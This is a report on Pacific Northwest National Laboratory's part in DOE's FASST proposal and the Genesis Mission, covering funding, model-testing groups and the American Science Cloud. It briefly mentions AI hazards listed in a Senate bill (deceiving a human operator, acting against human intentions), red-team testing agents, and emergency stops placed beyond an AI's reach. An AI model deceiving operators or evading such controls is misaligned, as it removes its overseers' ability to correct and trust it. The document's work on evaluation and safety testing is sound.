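# PNNL's role in the Department of Energy's FASST initiative and the Genesis Mission

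## From the FASST proposal to the Genesis Mission

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Richland, Washington, is one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Since 2024, DOE has put forward two large plans for using artificial intelligence (AI) in research. It announced the first, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in May 2024 under President Biden, but Congress never passed the bill that would have established it in law. President Trump launched the second, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. PNNL supported FASST and holds several leading posts in the Genesis Mission.

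DOE's work reaches well beyond energy. Its Office of Science is the country's largest single funder of basic research in the physical sciences, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The department's laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. They also run supercomputers and "user facilities", large shared instruments on which outside scientists can book time. Both AI plans are based on the observation that these machines have produced decades of scientific data, much of which is not yet in a form that an AI model can learn from.

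PNNL dates from 1965, and Battelle, a non-profit company, runs it for DOE. PNNL's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) lists the laboratory's strengths as chemistry, Earth sciences, biology and data science. In late 2023 PNNL created the Center for AI @PNNL, an institute that works across its departments. According to PNNL, the centre does AI research, recruits and trains staff, helps individual projects set up their AI, and handles outside partnerships. Its director, Court Corley, spoke for PNNL on FASST and later took a senior post in the Genesis Mission.

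Most of the public record on PNNL's role comes from PNNL or DOE, much of it in press releases. In such sources, promises, payments and finished work can be hard to tell apart, as they are for the FASST period.

### What DOE proposed in 2024

DOE announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". He was describing a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

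Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, made the case for FASST in a 2024 slide deck, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*. He traced the planning back to 2019 and counted more than 1,300 researchers who had contributed to it. His slides are the fullest account of the reasoning behind FASST.

DOE followed with a roadmap on 16 July. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The plan had four pillars:

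- AI-ready data, meaning data that DOE would clean, describe and format so that developers could train models on it directly. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such programmes, recorded that both classified and unclassified data were in scope.
- Computing, including a new generation of energy-efficient supercomputers and the network that links the laboratories.
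- Safe, secure and trustworthy AI models and systems.
- Applications of those models to particular problems in science, energy and national security.

Stevens presented the pillars as successive steps in a proposed process. DOE and NNSA supercomputers would use scientific datasets, ordinary text and computer code to train two families of foundation models, one for open science and one for national security. The laboratories would then tune these into many smaller models for tasks such as running experiments, speeding up simulations, or finding a material composition that would produce the desired properties. He outlined eleven models that DOE might build for separate fields, including the power grid, nuclear security, biological systems and carbon management.

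FASST was also meant to support AI governance. Stevens argued that any government wishing to regulate AI would need expertise "independent from the industry to be regulated", and that DOE could supply it as a "trusted neutral party". In his October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden had already directed DOE to develop tools for checking whether AI systems could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. A department that trains large models and holds weapons secrets is better placed than most to do this. Lockwood was otherwise sceptical of the plan but thought AI governance "the most compelling aspect" of it.

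The claim to neutrality has a limit, though, because DOE would have been independent of the AI companies but would still have built and promoted AI, with a budget that depended on the technology's promise. In the same slides, Stevens complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing to exploit its advantages.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

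*DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) pointed out the day after the roadmap appeared that FASST needed money from Congress. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorise funding on 10 July. In its original form, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. An authorisation permits later spending but doesn't supply the money, so DOE would still have needed funding from annual budgets if the bill had passed.

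The senators wanted at least eight AI research centres inside the national laboratories, each with a minimum of $30 million a year, and 500 newly hired and trained researchers. They also proposed a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems. DOE would have classified hazards including helping with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". This programme was the most concrete form of the governance aim, and it covered much more than protecting DOE's own data.

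The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee removed the $12 billion figure from the bill, although it is still cited. The committee approved the rewritten bill on 19 November 2024, and Manchin reported it to the full Senate two days later. The committee's text, in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), keeps the FASST programme, the eight centres and the list of hazards, to which it adds the vulnerability of AI systems to data compromise. It drops the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum for each centre. The only remaining authorisation, for "such sums as may be necessary", is in an unrelated section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories.

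The bill then went onto the Senate calendar as number 631. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists no recorded vote, and its last entry is dated 21 November 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A smaller House bill also failed. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 September 2024, according to *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024*, a page from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, now lists the bill as defunct. According to its entry, *Department of Energy AI Act*, the bill would have provided $300 million a year, an eighth of the original Senate figure. In November 2024, Lockwood said he could not give a timetable for FASST "because it is not funded".

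### What PNNL did under FASST

*PNNL Showcases AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo* (Mitchell-Jones, 2024) describes the laboratory's two sessions in DOE's pavilion at the expo where DOE announced FASST. Robert Rallo, a senior researcher, demonstrated PermitAI. PermitAI and PolicyAI are PNNL's tools for environmental permitting, the reviews that federal agencies carry out before approving projects such as power lines. The next day, Corley briefed visitors on the Center for AI and its three research areas: models tailored to fields such as the power grid, large language models that support complex decisions, and AI that uses less energy.

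Mitchell-Jones noted that DOE's announcements that spring also cited two reports PNNL had helped write, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* and a study of how power systems can use AI and machine learning. The first is more likely to count as a contribution to FASST, because Manchin and Murkowski named a 2024 laboratory workshop report called "AI for Energy", almost certainly the same report, as one of two documents DOE should base FASST's strategic plan on.

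On 26 July, ten days after the roadmap, PNNL (2024) stated that it had "partnered with the Department of Energy" to support FASST. The statement is one sentence in an article about an investors' conference in Seattle, and PNNL did not specify a task, budget or product. In the same article, Corley spoke about the future, saying that FASST "has the potential" to speed up discovery and "will enhance" the country's AI capabilities.

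Very little of this was work for FASST. PNNL was already demonstrating PermitAI at the event where DOE announced the initiative, so the tool cannot have been a product of it. The Center for AI was about half a year old by then, and the two reports were already written. The Senate bill also covered permitting tools in a separate section from the FASST programme. PNNL helped with the planning that led up to FASST, showed existing work alongside it and declared its support. No public record shows PNNL receiving FASST money or delivering anything under the FASST name.

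The FASST name faded during 2025. Slides that Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) circulated in February, a month after the change of president, still presented FASST with Stevens's diagram. When PNNL returned to the expo that summer, its researchers showed an AI assistant for chemists and a tool that spots defects in thin films, but *PNNL Demonstrates AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo* (Mitchell-Jones, 2025) did not mention FASST. PNNL was paying for some of that research itself, which helps explain why the work continued without the initiative.

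### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order, published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the task to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its central instruction is to the Secretary of Energy, who must build and operate an American Science and Security Platform. This is a shared system that brings together:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
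- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- secure access to government, commercial and synthetic datasets;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing under AI direction.

The Secretary also had to propose at least 20 national challenges for the Platform to address, in areas that include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and quantum science. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and brings in other agencies. The last of the order's deadlines is for a yearly report to the president on results, including "measurable scientific advances". The order also has detailed provisions on who owns inventions and how DOE should vet outside users. It commits no money, as McKenzie (2025) noted the day after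 it was issued in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, and every major step depends on funding from Congress.

The mission's best-known goal, "to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade," comes from DOE's press release of the same day, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and is not in the order either. DOE did not define productivity in the release or give a starting value, which makes the goal hard to test.

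At a House hearing in December 2025, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, came closer to defining how to measure its success. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he would judge it by computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These are sensible measures of the Platform, but they do not show whether a laboratory's research has become twice as productive.

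DOE organises the mission's work into five pillars, which are also absent from the order. PNNL's *Genesis Mission* lists them as AI models and autonomous agents; data; computing together with experimental and production facilities; the national challenges; and public–private partnerships. PNNL co-leads the models pillar. It also has posts in two of the mission's main projects, the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which develops the models, and the American Science Cloud (AmSC), which hosts them.

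The first money came on 10 December 2025, when DOE announced over $320 million in awards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) lists funding for AmSC, ModCon, 14 projects in robotics and laboratory automation, and 37 awards for preparing data and refining models. According to Zhang, AmSC received $40 million across four laboratories, and ModCon received $30 million, which went to Argonne. By those figures, the two projects that DOE called cornerstones of the mission received less than a quarter of the total.

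Observers disagree about how much of the $320 million was new. In his notes on the Genesis Mission, Lockwood wrote that DOE had "recolored" existing funds, citing $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running DOE programme in scientific computing, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion experiment. Zhang more cautiously described an apparent mixture of new and previously planned work, with some of the competitions dating from 2024.

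The evidence better supports the mixed reading. In July 2025, Congress provided $150 million for DOE to work towards self-improving AI models, mainly by cleaning up scientific data. This was new money for AI, although it came months before the Genesis Mission was named. However, Representative Deborah Ross told the December hearing that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science and had ended billions of dollars in grants.

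The mission has since expanded beyond DOE. In July 2026 Kratsios announced commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, totaling over $5 billion according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That total exceeds the $2.4 billion a year proposed for FASST, but the FASST money was for DOE alone.

### The two plans side by side

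The two designs have a great deal in common.

| Element | FASST (2024) | Genesis Mission (from 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | AI-ready data, classified and unclassified | Data from science, energy and security |
| Computing | Energy-efficient supercomputers and networks | Supercomputers plus experimental and production facilities |
| Models | Safe, secure and trustworthy models and systems | Frontier-class models and autonomous agents |
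| Applications | Models adapted to problems in science, energy and security | A published list of national challenges |
| Partnerships | Present in the plan, but not a pillar | A pillar |
| Advice on AI governance | Independent expertise for government | No counterpart in the order or the pillars |

The Genesis Mission keeps FASST's data, computing, models and applications, and what it adds is mostly a change of emphasis. The Senate bill already included self-driving laboratories as one of several shared resources, whereas the Genesis Mission treats robotic experiments as part of its basic equipment. AI agents are now central to the plan, which reflects how the technology developed between 2024 and 2026.

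The relationship with the AI companies changed more. Under FASST, DOE planned to develop its own leading foundation models, with industry as a partner. Bremer (2026), in slides for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described the Genesis models pillar as a combination of "frontier industry capability with DOE-specific expertise". DOE still plans to train models for particular fields, but it now expects to use the companies' most capable systems as well. That may well be the practical choice, given the cost of training such systems, but it weakens the case for DOE as a neutral judge of those companies.

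DOE appears to have dropped that ambition in any case. The extensive security provisions in Trump's order concern protecting data, computers and inventions from outsiders. The order has no equivalent of the Senate's list of hazards and gives DOE no role in advising on AI regulation. Safety had been a pillar of FASST. In the organisation chart in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), it is assigned to a safety and security team within the ModCon consortium, alongside teams for model evaluation, agents and AI self-improvement. Clean energy lost its place too. DOE had promised "clean energy technologies" in its 2024 roadmap, but in its 2025 announcement it spoke of "American energy dominance" through nuclear power, fusion and a modernised grid.

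No official document confirms that the Genesis Mission is FASST under a new name, although Lockwood wrote that FASST "has been replaced by Genesis". Neither Trump's order nor DOE's launch announcement mentions FASST, and DOE presented the mission as an outgrowth of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, wrote only that some aspects of FASST and the Genesis Mission are similar.

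The people involved are the strongest evidence of continuity. Bremer's list of the mission's technical leaders includes Stevens, who made the case for FASST in 2024, as deputy director, and Corley under "Models".

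## Building and testing AI models

### Who decides what

In *A National Security AI Platform*, Bremer names Corley and Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos National Laboratory as leaders of the Genesis Mission's models pillar, which plans AI models and agents for all of DOE, including NNSA. Corley's other job in the mission is deputy director of ModCon, under Stevens.

In *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, DOE promises that the pillar will provide commercial reasoning models tuned for DOE's work, foundation models for particular scientific fields, agents that can run simulations and experiments, and a searchable repository for all of them. DOE also promises open tools to test each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety". It had similarly promised safe and trustworthy models under FASST. The fact sheet does not specify which decisions Corley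 and Lawrence can make on their own.

ModCon is better documented. On 22 August 2025, three months before Trump's order, DOE issued *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025), which invited the national laboratories to propose it. DOE's award list names Stevens as principal investigator of the resulting $30 million project. The money is for services shared by all the scientific teams. The teams had separate seed funding, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026), a paper on how cosmologists might use the new tools. The award list doesn't break down the money by laboratory, so PNNL's share is unclear, as is the amount for safety testing.

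According to *The Transformational AI Models Consortium*, ModCon's GitHub page, DOE selects the "model teams", each of which builds models for one scientific field. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* credits the consortium with identifying the first teams, called seed teams. Both accounts could be true, since ModCon helps DOE with workshops, selection criteria and analysis of proposals. Each team works under a short charter that covers its milestones, datasets and evaluation methods. ModCon follows the team's progress through fortnightly meetings, monthly demonstrations and quarterly reviews. Stevens and Corley run the consortium with a council of team leaders. Their published plan has no procedure for stopping a model that does badly in tests.

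PNNL describes itself as co-leading ModCon. Corley's titles of deputy director and co-principal investigator support that description, but Argonne is the lead laboratory.

ModCon has four core teams:

- Baseline AI R&D Capabilities (BASE) develops shared AI software.
- Best Practices for Scientific Workflows studies how laboratories use AI in research and turns what works into templates and training.
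- Data Brokers and Standards helps researchers find, document and share data.
- Intellectual Property and Partnership Formation handles agreements with companies and universities.

### The shared AI team

Nathan Hodas of PNNL co-leads BASE with Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Berkeley Lab's *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with the Genesis Mission's ModCon* (2026), an interview with Wild, presents BASE as a Berkeley effort and doesn't mention Hodas, but DOE's organisation charts list both. BASE exists so that scientific teams don't each have to write the same supporting software. DOE's *What is ModCon?* (2026), the slides for a town hall on 3 April, lists BASE's six groups.

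| BASE group | Leader | What it supplies | PNNL members listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core agentic framework | Ian Foster, Argonne | Software for running thousands of AI agents together | None |
| AI-ready data | Shreyas Cholia, Berkeley Lab | Agents that prepare data for training | 2 of 7 |
| Evaluation | Stefan Wild, Berkeley Lab | Benchmarks and scoring tools | 1 of 9 |
| Multimodal reasoning | Sandeep Madireddy, Argonne | Models that combine several kinds of scientific data | None |
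| Safety and security | Nathan Hodas, PNNL | Agents that examine a model for weaknesses | 5 of 8 |
| Self-improving models | Ana Gainaru, Oak Ridge | Software that detects when a model has fallen behind new data and retrains it | None |

### The safety and security group

Hodas's PNNL colleagues in the safety group are Robin Cosbey, David Florey, Natalie Isenberg and Reilly Raab. The other three members come from Oak Ridge and Jefferson Lab. PNNL was already involved in federal AI testing as one of ten national laboratories on the TRAINS taskforce, which examines the national security risks of AI (PNNL, 2024). The ModCon group's task is instead to help scientists find faults in models they are building themselves.

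When ModCon surveyed model teams about the research they most needed, adversarial evaluation, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail, ranked third of 13 topics. Five teams named it, though only a small subset of the teams had replied by April.

*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) shows the group's design as a chain of AI agents that begins with a "fingerprinting" agent. The model team supplies its source code, a description of the model's purpose and training, instructions for running it, its architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and example inputs with their outputs. A large language model turns this material into a structured file for the other agents.

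Every later step depends on that file, so a gap in it could cause errors in all of them. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers asked AI auditors to find false claims in reports from three AI research systems, including their own. On the researchers' own system, which kept detailed records, the best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Another system left a disorganised folder of logs, code and figures, and all three auditors missed that its report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to grade it, which inflates the grade. Hodas's group would face the same difficulty with a model team that keeps poor records.

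*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recommends pairing an AI reader with checks that run the code, which takes more resources but reduces false assurance. The ModCon design allows this because the file includes instructions for running the model.

The uncertainty agent then estimates how far the team can rely on the model's predictions. In an invented example, a team trains five versions of a model on slightly different samples of its data to predict the strength of new alloys. For alloy A, the five predictions are 409, 410, 412, 414 and 415 megapascals. For alloy B, they are 350, 380, 395, 455 and 480. Both sets average 412, so a team that saw only the averages would treat the alloys alike. The wider spread for B shows that the model's predictions for it are less reliable, perhaps because few alloys in the training data contained the same elements. The team could measure more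 alloys like B, or set the model to give no answer in such cases.

Extra data would help less if the spread came from noise in the measurements. Specialists therefore separate uncertainty due to sparse data from uncertainty due to noisy data. Corley promises only "baseline uncertainty quantification" in the slides and names no method, so the agent may not train several versions as in the example.

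There is some evidence that AI agents can do this work. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025), agents and a human expert each built models of critical heat flux, the point at which boiling stops cooling a hot surface effectively. Both sets of models gave wider margins of error where data were sparse, such as for tubes less than 6 millimetres across. The test covered only one well-studied engineering problem and used different software from ModCon's, and results could differ on harder problems.

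Two more agents handle security. A red-team agent looks for exploitable weaknesses, and a blue-team agent looks for defences. Corley does not list the weaknesses they cover. The published design also does not mention the hazards in the 2024 Senate bill, such as helping to make weapons or deceiving a human operator, although the agents might be able to test for some of these.

An explainability agent examines how the model gets from particular inputs to its outputs. This can reveal that a model is giving correct outputs for the wrong reason. For example, an alloy model might have learned to recognise which laboratory made each sample, and would then fail on samples from other laboratories.

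The process ends with a report to the model team that suggests fixes. Researchers could run the agents on a laptop while writing code, run them automatically each time the code changes, or build them into a fuller testing environment. Automatic runs are probably the most useful, since a fault is easier to trace when only a few lines have changed. The design does not require anyone to act on the report's suggestions.

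The design best suits models that the laboratories train themselves. DOE's agents also rely on commercial models, whose makers generally keep the weights private, so the fingerprinting agent would have to leave that part of the file empty. An open model would avoid this problem, and Argonne National Laboratory is developing one, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee AI. Argonne plans to publish the model's weights and a technical report.

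So far, only the design of the safety agents is clearly public. Corley's slides give an address for the group's code on a DOE server, but it is unclear whether outsiders can open it. ModCon's GitHub page features code from the agent, data and self-improvement groups but none from the safety group. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, the consortium's current web page, lists uncertainty quantification and assurance among its aims but mentions no released safety agents. No paper or test results from the group appear to be public either. Model teams may be using the agents inside the laboratories, but outsiders can't tell how many faults the agents find or miss.

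The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, which names no author, offers teams practical advice. For adversarial testing, it suggests existing open-source tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak. It does not mention the ModCon agents, which suggests that they were not ready for general use when DOE wrote it. DOE also warns that testing tools "do not certify a system". That is a more realistic standard than the safety group's stated aim of developing methods and safeguards that "guarantee safety and security".

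### The evaluation suite

Wild's evaluation group is building the Genesis Mission Proving Ground, a common system for scoring models and agents. PNNL has a small part in this work, and Emily Saldanha is the only group member listed from the laboratory.

A user starts with a benchmark, which consists of tasks, data and a scoring method, and chooses a model or a set of agents to test. The software runs the tasks, logs the results and calculates standard measures such as accuracy. It also searches separately for strange answers, failures on rare cases and violations of known constraints. This search matters in science because a model with excellent average accuracy can still predict something physically impossible. Specialists in the field are eventually meant to review the results, which also go to a public-style leaderboard and to the group working on self-improving models.

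The Best Practices team, whose members include Isenberg and another PNNL researcher, Nathan Tallent, helps run the leaderboard. Its benchmarks include SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and tasks from the model teams on particle accelerators, microelectronics and X-ray imaging. Each benchmark must come with a reference solution and a description of its software, data and scoring, so others can repeat the test.

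This work is further along than the safety agents. At a hackathon on 7–9 April 2026, with more than 180 participants, staff ran the scoring software from start to finish on AmSC, the mission's shared computing environment. Corley lists the run as a success. It showed that the parts of the system work together, but not that a high score predicts useful science. He also lists gaps to close before October, including agents' trouble telling a stalled computing job from one that was still running.

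### Scaling laws

Hodas also works on scaling laws with Neil Getty of Argonne. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of smaller training runs, that predicts how a model's error will fall as the model, its dataset and the computing budget grow. A common form is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the error, *N* the size of the model and *D* the amount of data. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents from their smaller runs.

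The formula helps a team divide a fixed amount of computing between model size (*N*) and training data (*D*). Training requires computing roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a larger model must be trained on less data. The split is best when a small percentage increase in either would reduce the error by the same amount. If the two exponents are equal, *N* and *D* should each grow with the square root of the available computing, so a team with four times the computing should double both.

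*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, using a dataset of about 11 billion jets. The pattern was reliable only when the researchers adjusted the training procedure for each model size, because a large model can look worse than it is when its training is badly set up.

Hodas and Getty want to give ModCon's teams a standard way to do such analyses. By April 2026, they had used technical reports and other documentation to make a first check of which teams' models were suitable. Guides and training materials were still to come, but the Department of Energy was already suggesting that applicants in its 2026 funding competition use them to make projections. Neither the findings of that check nor any scaling law from the project appears to be public.

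Scaling laws could save a good deal of money, since a single large training run can use up much of a team's computing allowance, but extending the curve too far is risky. In *SensOFormer* (2026), a study of models for particle accelerators, the largest model and dataset in the range gave the lowest fitted error. This suggested that growth was still helping, but there was no data on where it would stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and notes that they predict technical measures rather than practical value. Following a scaling law may also require twice as much data, which is harder for scientific teams than for developers of ordinary text models because each new data point can take a week of laboratory work.

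### What the tests can establish

Software tests can show that a scientific model's code runs, that others can reproduce its results, that it obeys known laws such as the conservation of energy, and that it predicts measurements held back from training. They can also check its uncertainty estimates. If a model gives a 90% range for each prediction, about 90% of the held-back measurements should fall inside those ranges.

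These checks would not reveal an error shared by the training and test data. In the alloy example, suppose every measurement came from a machine that reads 10% too high. All five versions of the model would agree closely on alloy A, and their predictions would match the held-back measurements, but the true strength would be about 375 megapascals, not 412. The team would discover the error only by testing the alloy on another machine. The uncertainty agent would not detect it, because its estimate reflects only disagreement and scatter within the data it has.

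DOE warns teams in its guidance that agreement between two models does not establish correctness, since both may share the same errors. It advises them to treat AI outputs as unverified, compare important results with a trusted reference case and have a qualified person review them. *How to scale your HEP ML models* sets a stricter test for particle physics, where an improved method must ultimately hold up on real collision data.

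Experiments matter most in the areas where the Genesis Mission aims to achieve the most, such as developing new materials. A benchmark requires known answers, which don't exist for a material that nobody has made. Tests on familiar materials give some indication of how a model will do on a new one, but they become less reliable the more the new material differs from the familiar ones.

The safety of an AI agent also depends on its permissions. An accurate model can still cause damage if it can control an instrument or delete shared files. DOE's guidance therefore places the controls outside the model, with access limits in the surrounding software and emergency stops that the AI cannot change. The safety group's published design focuses on the model, so a good report from its agents would not show that these controls were in place.

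Another weakness is that ModCon's testers are not fully independent. DOE lists "independent scientific evaluation" among the things ModCon offers that the commercial market is unlikely to supply. The testers don't work for the AI companies, but they belong to the same consortium as the people who support the model teams (MTs), and ModCon states that it "succeeds only if MTs succeed". Testers who work closely with developers can find faults early and get them fixed. But to decide whether a model is fit to run a power grid or a nuclear facility, DOE would also need reviewers with no stake in the model's success.

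## Data, cloud services and computing

DOE plans to deliver ModCon's models and tools through the American Science Cloud (AmSC). Lockwood, in *American Science Cloud*, describes AmSC, for which Congress provided $40 million, as a software layer over DOE's existing supercomputers and networks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory leads the project under Gina Tourassi. According to introductory slides from the American Science Cloud (2025), work began on 1 October 2025 and was due to last 12 months.

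### Why DOE is linking existing facilities

DOE already has supercomputers and a fast network, ESnet, that connects all 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities, but it lacks a common way to use them. In Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), Inder Monga, a deputy leader of the American Science Cloud (AmSC), notes that these sites require dozens of different login systems and interfaces.

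The data are also hard to move. According to a second set of slides from the American Science Cloud (2026), DOE's accelerators, X-ray sources and similar facilities have exabytes of data. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours to copy one petabyte and two and a half years to copy an exabyte (1,000 petabytes). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes a system that "federates rather than centralizes", so AI can run where instruments and simulations produce data.

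The disadvantage is that every laboratory keeps its own machines, software and security rules, and AmSC has to make them work together. A single new centre would largely avoid this problem.

### From raw data to a published model

PNNL has more than 500 records from over 25 years of making solid oxide fuel cells, which produce electricity using thin ceramic layers. Its STEAM project is combining them with about 3,000 simulations and new sensor readings from the process that forms the ceramic into sheets. PNNL has not announced that it will put these data through AmSC, but they are a good example of the problems a dataset would typically present.

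| Step | PNNL's part | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the data | Aaron Tuor and Rohith Varikoti, in a group of seven | Berkeley Lab leads |
| Describe them | Chitra Sivaraman, on the standards team | Jefferson Lab, Idaho and the National Laboratory of the Rockies lead |
| Register them | No named lead | Jefferson Lab and Oak Ridge lead data services |
| Train a model | Roger Cass and Robert Rallo, on commercial clouds | Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley Lab provide supercomputers |
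| Publish it | A partner in the AI Discovery Engine | Oak Ridge and Argonne lead model services |

**Preparation.** The fuel-cell records are incomplete and, because they were kept for so long, may also use inconsistent units or column names. The preparation group is building a toolkit that lets an AI agent such as Claude or Codex run data-cleaning software and consult reference material. Under the group's working definition, given in the Department of Energy's town hall slides, a dataset is AI-ready if a model can load it with a single command and it comes with information about its contents.

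Loading scientific data is easier than preserving the context needed to interpret them. In Berkeley Lab's *Connecting Data, Computing, and AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Ana Kupresanin, who co-leads the Genesis Mission's data pillar, stresses that the meaning of scientific data depends on how researchers produced them, what they assumed and how uncertain the results are. An AI agent might fill in a missing furnace temperature with the average of the others. The file would then load without error, but a model would treat the invented value as a measurement.

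The agent can also draft a data card, which records where the data came from, who created them, how to get access and how others can use them. The Department of Energy wants a card for every dataset, regardless of size or sensitivity. For the most valuable published datasets, Sivaraman's team also wants people to write a longer datasheet, because much of the important knowledge is not in any file. For instance, an engineer might remember that the laboratory changed its powder supplier one year.

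PNNL would next register the dataset in AmSC's catalogue and specify who may use it. The catalogue holds descriptions of datasets, so the data can stay at PNNL. By April 2026, it gave access to eight existing catalogues containing petabytes of data. Researchers can search it or ask an agent which datasets are relevant to a topic.

*The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (Bard, 2026) describes how AmSC should handle a researcher's request to train a model. AmSC checks the researcher's identity, finds an available machine, copies the data there, starts the job and records what ran so that others can trace the result. The researcher can also choose a particular machine. The design did not initially allow one job to run at several facilities at once, according to the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*.

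**Publication.** The team then registers the finished model with a model card covering its training data, test results, limits and licence. Other researchers can build on the model or send it data to analyse while it runs on an AmSC machine. Kevin Rosso's team at PNNL, which is modelling fractured rock for geothermal energy, plans to release its models and datasets to AmSC under an open-source licence.

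### Connecting the commercial clouds

PNNL's clearest responsibility in AmSC is to connect commercial cloud providers. Cass leads this work with Jack Deslippe of Berkeley Lab, and Rallo is the principal investigator. Providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have their own accounts, commands and prices, which a researcher would otherwise have to learn.

According to the 2025 slides, Cass's group has to build a single interface for managing cloud services, consistent with the one AmSC uses for DOE's own machines, and work with the providers to make access easier. The fuel-cell team could then send much the same request to a commercial cloud if the laboratories' computers were full. The software would translate the request into the provider's commands, check the team's permissions and return the results.

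By January 2026, AmSC staff had connected Amazon Web Services in this way and were testing AI agents there. No similar connection to Google or Microsoft appears in the slides, although both companies are on AmSC's industry council.

Most of AmSC concerns DOE's own facilities. Lockwood goes further, arguing that AmSC has "virtually nothing to do with any commercial cloud providers" and that DOE chose to invent its own cloud, which is an exaggeration given the Amazon connection. Cass's group is one of 12 in the AmSC project.

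PNNL's work may matter more as company contributions grow. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Researchers can use donated cloud computing only if they can reach it easily and move their data there.

PNNL is also one of AmSC's "infrastructure partners", the laboratories that contribute resources to it. PNNL's contribution is listed only as "C3", apparently its Center for Continuum Computing. David Florey, a member of ModCon's safety group, coordinates between ModCon and AmSC for PNNL. He took over from Neeraj Kumar, who sits on AmSC's science council.

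### Finding models and moving work between machines

ModCon's Best Practices team developed the AI Discovery Engine with PNNL to help researchers find and combine the Platform's resources. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the engine suggests a workflow made up of DOE and NNSA models and agents. In April 2026 it drew on about 300 model and agent cards. The team planned to add cards for datasets and computers and to run the engine on AmSC.

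With those additions, the fuel-cell team could ask for a model that predicts defects in ceramics, data to test it on and a machine to run it. But because the engine relies on the descriptions, it could recommend a poor model if the model's card overstates its quality. It is unclear from DOE's slides which parts of the engine PNNL built or how often the engine's suggestions work.

PORTUS, a Phase I project led by PNNL's Nathan Tallent, addresses the later problem that a workflow that runs well on one machine can be very slow on another. Suppose a simulation produces 2 terabytes of results in each of 100 rounds, and a training program has to read them all. If both run on a supercomputer whose storage delivers 100 gigabytes per second, reading the results takes about half an hour in total. If the training program runs in a commercial cloud at the other end of a 10-gigabit-per-second connection,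 transferring them takes almost two days.

Tallent's team wants an AI coding agent to predict such delays and rewrite the workflow. The researchers will break workflows into pairs of steps, one that produces data and one that uses them. They will train models to predict how fast each kind of pair runs on different machines. The agent will use these predictions to compare options, such as moving the training program or shrinking the data before sending them. Measurements from live runs will keep the predictions up to date.

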